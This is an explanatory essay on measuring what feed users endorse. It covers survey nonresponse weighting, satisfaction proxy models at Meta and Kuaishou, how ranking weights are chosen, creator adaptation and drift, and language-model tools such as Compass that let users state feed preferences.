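Whatever a platform asks, the people who answer may differ from those who don't, which causes nonresponse bias. In an invented example, a platform shows 100,000 prompts asking whether a video was worthwhile, half to heavy users and half to light users. Heavy users answer 4% of their prompts, and 60% of their answers are yes. Light users answer 1% of theirs, and 30% of their answers are yes.

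The platform receives 2,500 answers, of which 1,350 are yes, or 54%. But heavy users gave four-fifths of the answers although they received only half the prompts. The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the probability p that a person of that kind would respond:

weighted share = Σ (yes ÷ p) / Σ (1 ÷ p)

Here "yes" is 1 if the person answered yes and 0 if they answered no, and the sums run over everyone who answered. A heavy user's answer counts 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 times, and a light user's counts 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 times.

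| | Prompts | Answers | Yes | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 25 | 30,000 |
| Light users | 50,000 | 500 | 150 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,500 | 1,350 | | 45,000 |

The weighted share is 45,000 out of 100,000, or 45%. This estimates the share of recommendations that were worthwhile, which differs from the average share per user because heavy users see more recommendations. If heavy users were a tenth of all users, the average share per user would be 33%.

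Real systems estimate p from many characteristics. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, time on the platform and activity, and weighted respondents to resemble everyone they had sampled. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every characteristic. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) at TikTok trained a model to predict who would submit an answer, and found that the number of surveys a user had answered before was one of the most useful predictors.

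Very large weights make an estimate unstable because a few unusual answers can dominate it, so platforms often cap the weights. With a cap of 50 in the example, the light users' answers count half as much as they should, and the estimate moves from 45% to 50%, back towards the raw figure. Christakopoulou and colleagues accepted this trade-off and limited their weights to a middle range. In a live test, weighting reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, mostly among groups of users who seldom answered surveys. Unsatisfying experiences increased slightly in the group that answered most.

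### What weighting cannot repair

The correction assumes that, among people who look alike to the platform, those who answer have the same opinions as those who don't. One reason to doubt this is that Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with satisfaction. Similarly, MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one, since people mostly watch what they expect to like. Chen and colleagues could allow for this because they had recorded the expectations beforehand, but a feed usually has no such record.

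In the invented example, suppose satisfied people are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied people in the same group, or half as likely. The platform would receive the same 2,500 answers in every row of this table.

| Who is more likely to answer | Heavy users who would say yes | Light users who would say yes | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied people, by two to one | 43% | 18% | 30% |
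| Neither | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Dissatisfied people, by two to one | 75% | 46% | 61% |

Sampling error in the 45% figure is only about two percentage points either way, so a platform that published only that margin would greatly overstate its certainty. *PUID* (2026) explains that response probabilities estimated from observed factors are wrong when unobserved factors also affect who responds. It describes methods that assume a limit on how far these hidden factors can distort the weights. The table does this in a simple form, and a platform could publish the resulting range alongside its estimate. The platform could also pay a random sample of nonrespondents to answer the question and see whether they were less satisfied.

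*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomised experiments don't remove the bias either, because people in both groups can still decline to answer. If a new ranking annoyed light users so much that they all stopped answering, the raw share of yes answers would rise from 54% to 60% without anybody being happier. Weighting couldn't correct this, because there would be no answers from light users to weight.

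It is also hard to check whether a correction has worked. Yu and colleagues report that weighting made their predictions more accurate for the quarter of cases least likely to get an answer, raising AUC on the satisfaction survey from 0.71 to 0.855. But they could check predictions only against the answers they received, and people who answer reluctantly may still differ from people who never answer.

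### Flattering answers, personal scales and fatigue

Even if everybody answered, some answers would be misleading, because people may say what reflects well on them. Ruth might call a lecture "mostly" worth her time because she thinks it ought to have been. Researchers have long used indirect questions to avoid some of this bias, as Cunningham and colleagues note. One example is asking whether a post would make people angry. But Ruth then has to guess about strangers. She may know that a quarrel would anger most people and still be glad she saw it. Indirect questions are therefore better for finding offensive posts than for learning what each user endorses.

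Other answers mean nothing. TikTok's satisfaction survey lets users say they liked a video, disliked it, or neither, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may choose at random. Weighting can make this worse, because a careless answer from someone who seldom responds counts many times.

People also use rating scales differently. Chen and colleagues describe a film rating as the sum of the film's general appeal, the member's generosity with stars, how well the film suits the member, and chance. Generosity can account for much of the rating. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) studied an app where people could dislike, like or "super-like" songs, and found that a rating was more closely related to the user's average than to the song's. A video shown mainly to generous raters would therefore look better than it is.

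Subtracting each person's average removes this effect, but a platform needs several answers from each person to calculate that average, and Ruth gives fewer than eight a year. Subtraction can also hide a bad feed, because if Ruth's ratings are low for that reason, the platform will mistake her for a harsh rater. How generously Ruth rates matters little for ranking her own feed, because it affects all her ratings equally. It matters much more when a platform compares users or countries, or trains one model on everybody's answers.

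Asking more often would supply more answers per person, but each prompt interrupts someone. Bakhshi and colleagues always let users skip the question. POPROX, a news-recommendation platform for researchers, relies on unpaid volunteers and tries to limit the burden on them. It measures each aspect of their experience with a single question, rotates some of its surveys, and is looking into whether it needs to offer incentives (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, 2025). An A/B test can measure how these requests affect users. *When a voice assistant asks for feedback* describes one that compared customers who received requests for feedback with those who didn't. A feed could likewise leave a random group unsurveyed and track whether the others begin to use the app less or answer more carelessly.

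### Asking at once, after days or after months

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people immediately after the video so their answers would not rely on memory, but that is too soon to judge content such as repair guides.

A platform can also ask before the user has seen an item. MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, were followed by a rating at least a day later. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the models that Chen and colleagues trained. Adding the guess to the models' other inputs reduced the average squared error by 26%. People evidently know things about their own tastes that their records don't show. Answering a question in advance takes little time compared with watching a film or reading a long article, but a user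 might as well just watch a thirty-second clip.

A survey sent days after a user sees an item works only if they still remember it. In an experiment in *Surprisingness and Occupational Engagement Influence Affective Forecasting in Career-Relevant Contexts*, every participant could pick out the video they had watched a week earlier and recall its main event. But each had chosen and watched just one video under study conditions, while a feed user may scroll past two hundred. A delayed feed survey would need to show the item again and should let users answer that they don't remember it. That answer is also informative, although users may forget items that were worthwhile.

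Delaying the question also changes who can answer it. Some platforms ask about a user's last session at the start of the next one, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anyone who disliked the session enough to quit never sees the question. The platform would have to reach those people by email or some other way, and fewer of them would probably reply.

After several months, few people could judge a particular clip, so it makes sense to ask about the whole period. For example, OpenAI's question for its video app Sora is about how users feel looking back over six months.

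No published study appears to have asked users to judge the same feed items immediately and again days or weeks later, and no large public data set of delayed feed ratings seems to exist. The POPROX paper says that little to no published research has looked at how users' experience of recommenders develops over time. The closest evidence comes from other settings.

In *From Experience to Memory*, 40 people watched a virtual-reality film and rated how positive the experience had been on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.88 immediately afterwards and 5.08 about a week later, a statistically significant fall. *Memorable meals* measured how happy people were with their meals over eight days and how happy they later remembered being. The average was 80.44 at the time, 75.35 when they looked back at the end of the study, and 79.31 four weeks later, so ratings don't always keep falling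 with time. Memory may also work differently at different delays. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the influence of an experience's peak and end weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks.

MovieLens has 1,444 cases in which a member rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings were identical in 49% of cases and had a correlation of 0.86, so opinions of films seem fairly stable. But nobody knows how soon after watching a film members first rated it, and people probably form firmer opinions of a two-hour film they care enough about to rate twice than of a clip in a feed.

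For ranking, a change in the order of ratings matters more than a general rise or fall over time. If every video lost 0.8 points after a week, immediate answers would still rank the videos correctly. But they would mislead the platform if videos of quarrels lost two points while repair guides gained one. The averages above can't show whether this happens.

To measure how a week's delay changes users' answers, a platform could randomly assign users to be asked immediately, after a week, or both times. The groups asked only once are needed because people who have already given an opinion may repeat it to be consistent. Few users would answer both times. If 2% of people answered each time, a million initial prompts would produce 20,000 immediate answers and only 400 complete pairs. The true number of pairs would probably be higher, since people who have answered once are more likely to answer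 again, but those pairs would come from the users most willing to fill in surveys.

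## Turning a few survey answers into a ranking signal

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a questionnaire from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which receives fewer than one answer for every 10,000 videos people watch. To rank videos, Kuaishou also needs scores for those without answers, including candidates that nobody has watched yet. Platforms fill this gap with a proxy model, which learns from the few answers to predict what each user would say about each item.

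The platform then has to check that the predicted probabilities are accurate, add them to the value formula, choose a weight for them and run an A/B test. It also has to keep surveying afterwards, because users and creators react to the new ranking.

### Meta's proxy for Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a proxy called the User True Interest Survey model, which helps rank videos on Facebook Reels. Every day, Meta shows the Interest Matching question in randomly chosen viewing sessions, asking users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for who sees the survey and who replies, then reduces each one to "match" or "no match". This simplifies training and removes some of the noise in how people use the scale.

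A few thousand answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, so the proxy is a small layer on top of Meta's main model, which already predicts likes, shares and other behaviour from a huge amount of data. The layer takes these predictions, along with some features of the user and the video, and learns to combine them into the probability of a match. For example, it might learn that a video the user will probably finish and share is more often a match than one the user will probably finish but not share.

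Meta compared the layer with its earlier rule of thumb for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users also called matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that were predicted, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were matches, so 1,000 answers would divide roughly as follows.

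| | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches it found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches it missed | 215 | 133 |
| Non-matches it took for matches | 190 | 151 |
| Non-matches it recognised | 417 | 456 |

The old rule was a weak baseline. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, and calling every video a non-match would have been right 61% of the time, more often than the rule was. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks are not matches. Comparing it with the best of the main model's existing predictions would have been a harder test.

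Meta uses the proxy at two stages. In late ranking, its score is one more term in the value formula, giving a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demoting those with low predicted interest. In retrieval, the search that gathers candidates, Meta uses the predictions to rebuild each user's interest profile and to train the search models to imitate the proxy. Using the proxy in retrieval matters because late ranking can only reorder the candidates it receives. If there are no repair guides among them, increasing the proxy's weight won't put one in Ruth's feed. But using the proxy in retrieval also makes its mistakes harder to discover. If it wrongly excludes repair guides, Ruth never sees one, so Meta can't ask her about it in a survey.

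Meta describes the system's output as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video, but the survey question covers only interests, which is narrower than endorsement. A platform can use survey answers in ranking this way, but to rank by endorsement, Meta would have to train the system on answers to a different question.

### What the predicted probability refers to

Reducing a five-point scale to two classes changes what the prediction means, especially if the platform discards some answers. In their proxy for the Retentive Relevance survey, also at Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two answers as positive and the bottom two as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse at telling positive from negative. Suppose 30% of users would answer positively about a video, 30% negatively and 40% neutrally. A model trained this way would learn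 to predict a 0.5 probability of a positive answer, although only 30% of users would give one.

The probabilities also need to be calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts 0.8, about 80% of people say yes. Halving every probability would do no harm in a feed ranked by endorsement alone, because the videos would stay in the same order. But in a value formula, it would halve the influence of endorsement relative to likes and replies. A platform can check calibration by grouping predictions into bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of people who said yes, using answers kept out of the training data.

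Bakhshi and colleagues reduced their dependence on exact probabilities by acting only on confident predictions. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, then

final score = base score + α, if p is above 0.76

final score = base score − β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and the score doesn't change in between. Engineers set α and β. The boost is the same for every video above the upper threshold, while the demotion grows as p falls. Above the upper threshold, 80% of the predictions were right. Below the lower one only 60% were, so about four in ten of the videos that the system would demote had received a positive answer. The model had given each of those videos less than a 38% chance of one, which suggests that its low probabilities were slightly too low.

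### The quarrel and the repair guide again

In the invented formula from the start, Post A, the quarrel, scored 1.25 and Post B, the repair guide, scored 0.45. Suppose a proxy now predicts that Ruth would endorse the quarrel with probability 0.3 and the guide with probability 0.8. The new formula is

new score = old score + w × P(endorsement)

where w is the endorsement weight. The guide gains 0.5w on the quarrel and has a deficit of 0.8 to make up, so it overtakes when w exceeds 1.6.

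| Endorsement weight | Post A, the quarrel | Post B, the repair guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 2.85 |

A weight of 1.6 has a large effect, even though the reply weight is 10, because users endorse posts far more often than they reply to them. At a weight of 2, endorsement supplies 1.6 of the guide's 2.05 points. With the thresholds that Bakhshi and colleagues used, the guide would get the boost and the quarrel would get a small demotion. If β were 0.5, the guide would need a boost of more than 0.76, which exceeds its original score, so a modest boost would leave the quarrel ranked first.

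### When the proxy is worse at judging some content

The calculation assumes that the proxy is equally accurate for both posts. Practitioners from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same proxy performed differently for different kinds of content, such as cats and politics, and for different users.

If the survey had reached few people who watch repair guides, the proxy might give the guide 0.6 instead of 0.8. The guide would then need a weight above 2.67 to overtake the quarrel. If the proxy also gave the quarrel 0.4 instead of 0.3, the weight would have to exceed 4. A platform that had set the weight to 2 would keep ranking the quarrel first and have no sign of the error.

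Random errors do damage too, even if they average out to zero, because the ranking selects the videos the proxy overestimates most. The largest overestimates occur where its predictions are least precise. Suppose the feed has 100 quarrels and 100 repair guides to choose from, and Ruth would endorse exactly half of each. The proxy's predictions are centered on the correct value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for guides and 0.15 for quarrels. If the platform picks the ten videos with the highest predictions, nearly all of them will be quarrels. Their average predicted endorsement will be about 0.76, but Ruth would still endorse only half.

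One remedy, suggested by participants in the workshop, is to ask more questions about the content that the proxy judges badly. Another is to pull uncertain predictions back towards the average before ranking. Two recent papers on short-video ranking also address the problem. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses uncertainty to reduce bias in satisfaction labels, and *DrEM* (2026) makes the ranking less sensitive to noisy predictions of what users prefer. Both report further gains in seven-day tests from adding their methods to Kuaishou's questionnaire-based system. But they measured user satisfaction by retention, viewing and interactions such as likes, so their results don't show that users endorsed more of what they saw.

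### How engagement bias returns through the proxy

A proxy can be wrong about one kind of content because of the features it uses. Suppose a proxy's only input is predicted viewing time. Among the surveyed videos that people watch for a long time, four-fifths are repair guides, which users endorse 75% of the time, and one-fifth are quarrels, which they endorse 25% of the time. Because the proxy's predictions depend only on viewing time, it predicts 0.65 for all of these videos. That is calibrated for the group as a whole, but it is 0.4 too high for every quarrel and 0.1 too low for every guide. If Posts A and B both received 0.65, no endorsement weight could put the guide first.

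Real proxies use more information than this. Bakhshi and colleagues' proxy used predicted engagement, engagement rates, details of the content and signs of negative feedback. Still, they found that survey answers shared very little information with any single engagement signal. A proxy that relies mainly on such signals can learn only as much about the answers as those signals contain, although several signals together may contain more than any one alone. To measure what is lost, a platform could check whether, among videos with equal predicted engagement, the proxy still separates those that users endorsed from those they didn't.

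It could also train the proxy on the content itself. According to thenote.app's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, a summary of a post by Pinterest, the company asked users to rate images and trained a model to predict visual quality from image embeddings (numerical descriptions of what a picture contains). Such a model doesn't need click counts. But users' survey answers may depend on things that neither the content nor early engagement shows. For example, a picture of a repaired tap doesn't show whether the instructions work.

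Kuaishou's engineers built a system called EASQ because a model that learns from survey answers and behavioural data together can lose the rare answers among the behavioural data. EASQ learns from the answers through a small separate set of parameters that behavioural data can't overwrite. It uses what it has learned to train the main model to prefer videos that users called satisfying over ones they called unsatisfying. Both the separate parameters and the main model keep learning as new answers arrive. In offline tests, EASQ ordered videos about 3% better on average than an earlier method that used a separate satisfaction model.

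EASQ has no endorsement term in its final formula because the main model's score already includes the effect of the survey. Engineers still have to choose weights, because the training objective adds errors in predicting behaviour to errors in matching survey preferences, and they must decide how much each kind counts.

### Choosing the weight

The weight a platform gives each signal should depend on both how well the signal reflects what users value and how accurately the platform can predict it. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out the best compromise between the two in a model with one user and two competing creators, one of whom makes the item the user would value more on reflection. The platform ranks the two items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, and the user benefits if the better item comes first.

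For each behaviour, value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to show it for the better item than for the worse one. Noise is the variance of the platform's prediction, which is high when it has little data. If creators do nothing to influence the ranking, the best weights are proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose the better of two items has an endorsement probability 0.5 higher than the worse one, but a like probability only 0.1 higher. Because endorsement predictions are based on few survey answers, their variance is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for like predictions. The formula gives endorsement a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 and likes a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, so likes should count twice as much even though they are a weaker sign of what the user values. These weights put the better item first 91% of the time, compared with 88% for weights based on value-faithfulness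 alone. If more survey answers reduced the variance of endorsement predictions to 0.02, the endorsement weight would rise to 25, two and a half times the weight for likes. The right weight therefore depends partly on how many answers the platform has collected.

In the model, a behaviour counts against an item if it is more common for worse items. If Posts A and B were typical, a predicted reply would lower a post's score. Real replies are harder to interpret, because people also reply to friends.

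The formula assumes that errors in predicting different behaviours are independent. A proxy like Meta's would violate this assumption because its inputs are the main model's predictions. If the main model overestimated how likely Ruth was to share a quarrel, the proxy might overestimate her interest in it for the same reason, and the value formula would count one mistake twice. The calculation would therefore also need a term for how the errors vary together.

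Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, using the six reactions available at the time. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed real value and measured every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They estimated weights from each month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. Their weights produced more value by this measure than weights that ignored noise, and more than Facebook's own, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula wasn't designed for either.

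The comparison supports taking noise into account. It is weaker evidence about endorsement, because "love" is a form of engagement, and a reader can love a false story. Also, no one saw the re-ranked links, so users and publishers could not react to them.

### How creators adapt

Creators learn what a ranking rewards. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli and colleagues cite, European political parties felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. In the model, creators can put effort into getting people to react to an item without improving it, for example by giving it a misleading title. Each creator puts more effort into this when a behaviour carries more weight in the ranking and is easier to manipulate.

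Both creators end up making the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the order of the items doesn't change. The best weights for the user are therefore the same with or without manipulation. Creators would be better off if the platform favoured behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because they would waste less effort.

This result is reassuring for users, but it depends on both creators finding it equally easy to raise their predicted endorsement. If both raised it by 0.1, the guide would still overtake the quarrel at a weight of 1.6. But people who produce quarrels for a living may be much better at raising it than someone who posts a guide for friends. If the quarrel alone gained 0.2, the required weight would rise to 2.67. The result also fails if creators respond as a platform would hope, by making better items.

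Creators can't easily manipulate the survey, because the platform randomly chooses who sees it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that engagement and controls such as reporting can be gamed, and describe platforms limiting the influence of reports in response. But the ranking uses the proxy's prediction, which depends on features that creators can copy. If videos that open with a shot of tools tend to get good answers, a creator can add that shot to the start of a video of a quarrel. The video's predicted endorsement would rise immediately, and the platform would find out only after enough viewers of such videos had answered the survey.

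### Running the test

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a platform can set an objective: the company's overall goals, a team's goals over six to twelve months, the measures used to decide whether to launch a change after a test of a week or two, and the terms in the value formula. A platform can add endorsement to the formula and still decide launches by engagement or retention (the share of users who come back). Its engineers would then increase the endorsement weight only as long as those figures didn't fall. If viewing time started to fall at a weight of 1, they would never reach 1.6, and Ruth would still see the quarrel first.

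A test of endorsement has to include new survey answers from both groups. If 40% of answers are positive under the old ranking, a platform needs about 9,500 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42%. At a 2% response rate, it has to show each group about 475,000 prompts.

Published live-test results are available for three systems from 2026. The two EASQ figures in each cell come from separate settings on the platform.

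| | Meta's True Interest model | Retentive Relevance | EASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the survey asks | Whether the video matches the user's interests | Whether the user is likely to return for more | Whether the user is satisfied with the video |
| Test | More than 10 million users | 14 days | 7 days |
| Favourable answers | +5.4% | Not reported | +0.929%, +0.531% |
| Unfavourable answers | −6.84% | Not reported | −0.652%, −1.129% |
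| Return to the platform | Improved, no figure | Sessions +0.030% | Seven-day measure +0.042%, +0.043% |
| Engagement | Total +5.2% | Like rate +0.169% | Watch time +0.563%, +0.456% |

The companies reported all these figures themselves. Meta's are by far the largest, with a rise in favourable answers at least five times EASQ's. This may be partly because Meta's model replaced a weak rule and was also used in retrieval. But Meta's announcement omits the margins of error, the length of the test and the definition of total engagement, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If Meta's figures are relative changes and 39% of answers were favourable before, about 41% would be favourable afterwards.

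In Meta's and Kuaishou's surveys, the new rankings improved the answers they were designed to improve. Neither company reports asking users in the two groups a different question, such as whether the videos were worth their time. The rise in engagement shows that a survey-based signal can be added without reducing engagement, at least at the weights these companies chose, but it doesn't substitute for answers to such a question.

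### Watching for drift

A proxy learns from answers about the old feed. Once it changes the feed, people see different videos, creators adapt and tastes shift, so the relationship between its inputs and users' answers can change. Suppose the proxy predicts in January that users will endorse 62% of what they see, and 61% of answers are positive. In June it predicts 66%, but only 52% are positive. The platform should suspect that creators have learned to imitate the features the proxy scores highly, or that its errors have grown for content it now shows more often. Comparing predictions with answers separately for each kind of content would help find the cause.

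Regular retraining keeps predictions close to the answers, as EASQ's continuous updates aim to do, but it can also hide a decline in those answers. A retrained model might correctly predict 52% in June, and a platform that checked only the model's accuracy would miss the drop. The platform therefore also needs to track the answers themselves, using the same question and a random sample that it never uses for training. Some of that sample should come from videos the proxy ranks low, shown at random to a few users, because the platform can't otherwise learn that it was wrong to hide them.

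### What practitioners agreed in 2024

When Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in 2024, most of what outsiders knew about proxies came from company blogs and leaked documents. The 18 workshop participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing posts in chronological order, and that adding measures of quality often keeps even more. Many had found that content with higher predicted engagement tends to be lower in quality, especially in politics and health. Several had found that content tends to be better when a varied group of people engages with it, so the variety of people engaging may be a more useful input for a proxy than the total number of reactions.

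The paper also cites an internal Facebook test from 2020, in which ranking political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey reduced views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days. That survey question is closer to endorsement than any of the three in the table, but the result doesn't show whether users were happier with their feeds.

One platform reported that its proxies typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. At that correlation, the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would get answers only about a third of a standard deviation better than average. Meta's offline figures imply a correlation of about 0.14 for its old rule and 0.41 for its new model. The comparison is rough, because the surveys differ and Meta reduced both answers and predictions to two classes, but it suggests that proxies can now predict answers considerably better than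 the typical proxy did in 2024.

Practitioners were less sure how to choose weights. Experiments could compare only a few of the possible combinations, and hidden differences between users biased estimates from ordinary usage data. The 2026 papers don't solve this. Bakhshi and colleagues explain how they chose their two thresholds but treat the sizes of the boost and demotion as settings to tune. EASQ's engineers tried several values and kept those that worked best.

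The paper's abstract states that item surveys can increase retention, but its main text reports only correlations that some platforms had seen, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. Three tests from 2026, two by Meta and one by Kuaishou, now provide some. Users came back more in all three, but the two tests with published figures showed gains of less than 0.05% over one or two weeks, which is far too short to show whether people stay for months.

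## Letting users state and revise what they want from a feed

A proxy model has to infer what Ruth wants using a handful of survey answers. She could instead tell the platform directly by writing "more home repairs, fewer strangers quarrelling". Language models have made such requests much more useful because they can assess whether a post fits a plain-language description.

Ruth can answer a survey in a second or two by reacting to what is on the screen. Writing an instruction takes longer, and she has to think of it herself, but one instruction can apply to every post in her feed, whereas she answers fewer than eight surveys a year.

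A survey answer shows how a user rates a particular item, but not why. If Ruth calls a tap guide worthwhile, the platform can't tell whether she wants more plumbing or more short, practical videos. An instruction does give a reason, but often a broad one. A request for "home repairs", for example, covers the concise guide, the padded series and a video of a man shouting about his builder.

Outdated instructions cause more trouble than outdated survey answers. Ruth's survey answer from March is still a correct record of what she thought then, and newer answers gradually outweigh it. But an instruction keeps changing the feed until it expires or she cancels it, so the plumbing videos she asked for keep coming after the tap is fixed.

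A user's instruction to a feed is a stated preference, and it is good evidence of a reflective preference only if the user thought about it before writing it and can correct it after seeing the results. Two studies from 2026 tried to help people think through and correct their instructions, one with an interview before the feed existed and the other with prompts during browsing.

### An interview before building the feed

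Many people want control over their feeds but struggle to describe what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. For example, someone might ask for funny posts without deciding how much sarcasm is acceptable, and realize this only when the feed fills with it.

The researchers had a language model interview people about the purpose of their feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, the user marked the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then wrote a detailed specification. A language model used the specification to filter and score posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. One participant had asked for unbiased, reliable news. Their specification assigned scores of 0.8 to 1.0 to posts such as a short, factual update on US politics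 with a link to a reputable source, and zero to rumours presented as fact.

The study had 400 participants in the United States. Each first described a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to do the interview or to write a second description after reading a short list of things to consider. Participants rated the top twenty posts from each of their two feeds and said which feed they preferred.

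| | After the interview | After the written list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

People in the interview group liked 50% of the posts in their first feed and 56% in their second, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The written list produced no reliable improvement, and several people who used it said their two feeds were much the same. The interview took longer, but participants found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

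Almost the same share of people in both groups preferred their first feed, so the interview's advantage came from fewer people having no preference. Many of those who preferred their first feed found the interview feed too narrow or repetitive. Others got irrelevant posts because their specifications ruled out most of the available ones. The system searched at most 20,000 posts, and a larger pool would probably have helped.

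The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Participants who had done it rated their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs. In the researchers' statistical model, the interview group's ratings started 0.31 lower (in log-odds), and the interview feed raised them by 0.25. Taken literally, these estimates mean that people liked their interview feeds about as much as the other group liked feeds they had described without help. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview prompted deeper reflection. If so, the lower ratings may be more considered, but interviewing users might also make them less satisfied with everything else a platform shows them.

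### Collecting preferences during browsing

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects and revises preferences while people scroll through YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. The extension doesn't need YouTube's cooperation.

Suppose Ruth installs Compass, types "home repairs" and marks it "See More". A language model expands this into a rubric, a list of the kinds of video that count, such as plumbing guides. YouTube loads a queue of videos before she reaches them, and Compass collects each video's title, description and three thumbnails. Another model writes a short summary from these. Compass then converts the summary and the rubric into embeddings and counts the video as a match if their similarity is above a threshold.

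When a video falls near the threshold, Compass prompts Ruth for feedback on it. If she says she wants more videos like one on restoring furniture, Compass adds that video as an example and expands the rubric to include furniture. Other prompts suggest new preferences. If she watches several videos of quarrels and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for quarrels. It also occasionally shows her summaries of what she has been watching and how her preferences have changed the feed.

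Compass then checks whether at least 6% of the videos in her feed over the past 48 hours matched "home repairs". If only 8 out of 200 (4%) did, Compass searches for repair videos and plays and likes some of them in a background tab. This simulates engagement, which YouTube's ranking responds to. If the ranking is slow to respond, Compass inserts a repair video when she next swipes. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she reaches them.

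### What a trial with 15 people can show

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people for ten days and a simpler version to seven others. Users of the simpler version could write preferences, and the software filtered out "Avoid" videos and steered YouTube once for each new "See More" preference. It showed no prompts, and users had to press a button to steer the feed again. Participants could complete up to five half-hour sessions.

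| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Watched videos that matched an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated engagement | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All the differences except the one for "Avoid" videos were statistically significant. The two groups had eight and seven people, which makes 56 possible pairs with one person from each group. In 50 of those pairs, the Compass user saw a larger share of "See More" videos. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent difference, but a sample this small gives only a rough idea of how large the difference is.

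The groups also differed from the start. Five of the seven people with the simpler version reported more than two hours of daily use, compared with none of the Compass users, and heavy users might scroll less purposefully with any tool. The researchers assigned people to the groups alternately rather than at random. They recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, and 14 of the 15 were aged 18 to 24. The researchers describe their results as suggestive rather than definitive.

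The 49.3% is the share of videos that software classified as matching people's instructions, not the share that people said they wanted. The scoring method was a simpler version of the one Compass used to choose videos, so the two would probably make errors on the same videos, which could inflate Compass's score. Compass users reported feeling significantly more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but that difference was not significant. The trial is fairly good evidence that Compass carries out instructions, but weak evidence that people endorse the results.

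The gap may also have been temporary. The share of matching videos rose by about six percentage points per session in the group using the simpler version and stayed flat in the group using Compass. If those trends had continued, the two groups would have had equal shares after a few more sessions.

Compass users made more refinements partly because they had an extra way to make them. Of their 92 refinements, 73 were responses in the feed, which the simpler version didn't allow. Without those, the eight Compass users made 19 refinements, or 2.4 each, while the seven users of the simpler version made one in total. The remaining difference is still large, which suggests that the prompts kept people thinking about their preferences.

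Most refinements were also simple. In 76 of the 92, people marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference, and they edited the wording in only ten. Marking an example is much like answering an item survey, except that it immediately changes how the system interprets that person's request. Platforms might get more survey answers if users could see their answers have a similar effect.

### Controls on Instagram and Threads

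By late 2026, Meta offered written controls on Instagram and Threads, its text-based social network. The details in the table come from Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) and two Meta announcements about Threads, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) and *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026).

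| Control | What the user does | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm, Instagram | Edits a list of topics that Instagram has inferred, or adds new ones | Recommendations in the main feed, Reels and Explore | No stated limit |
| Dear Algo, Threads | Writes a public post starting "Dear Algo" | The Threads feed | Three days |
| Your Algo, Threads | Makes a private request | The Threads feed | One, three or seven days, chosen by the user |

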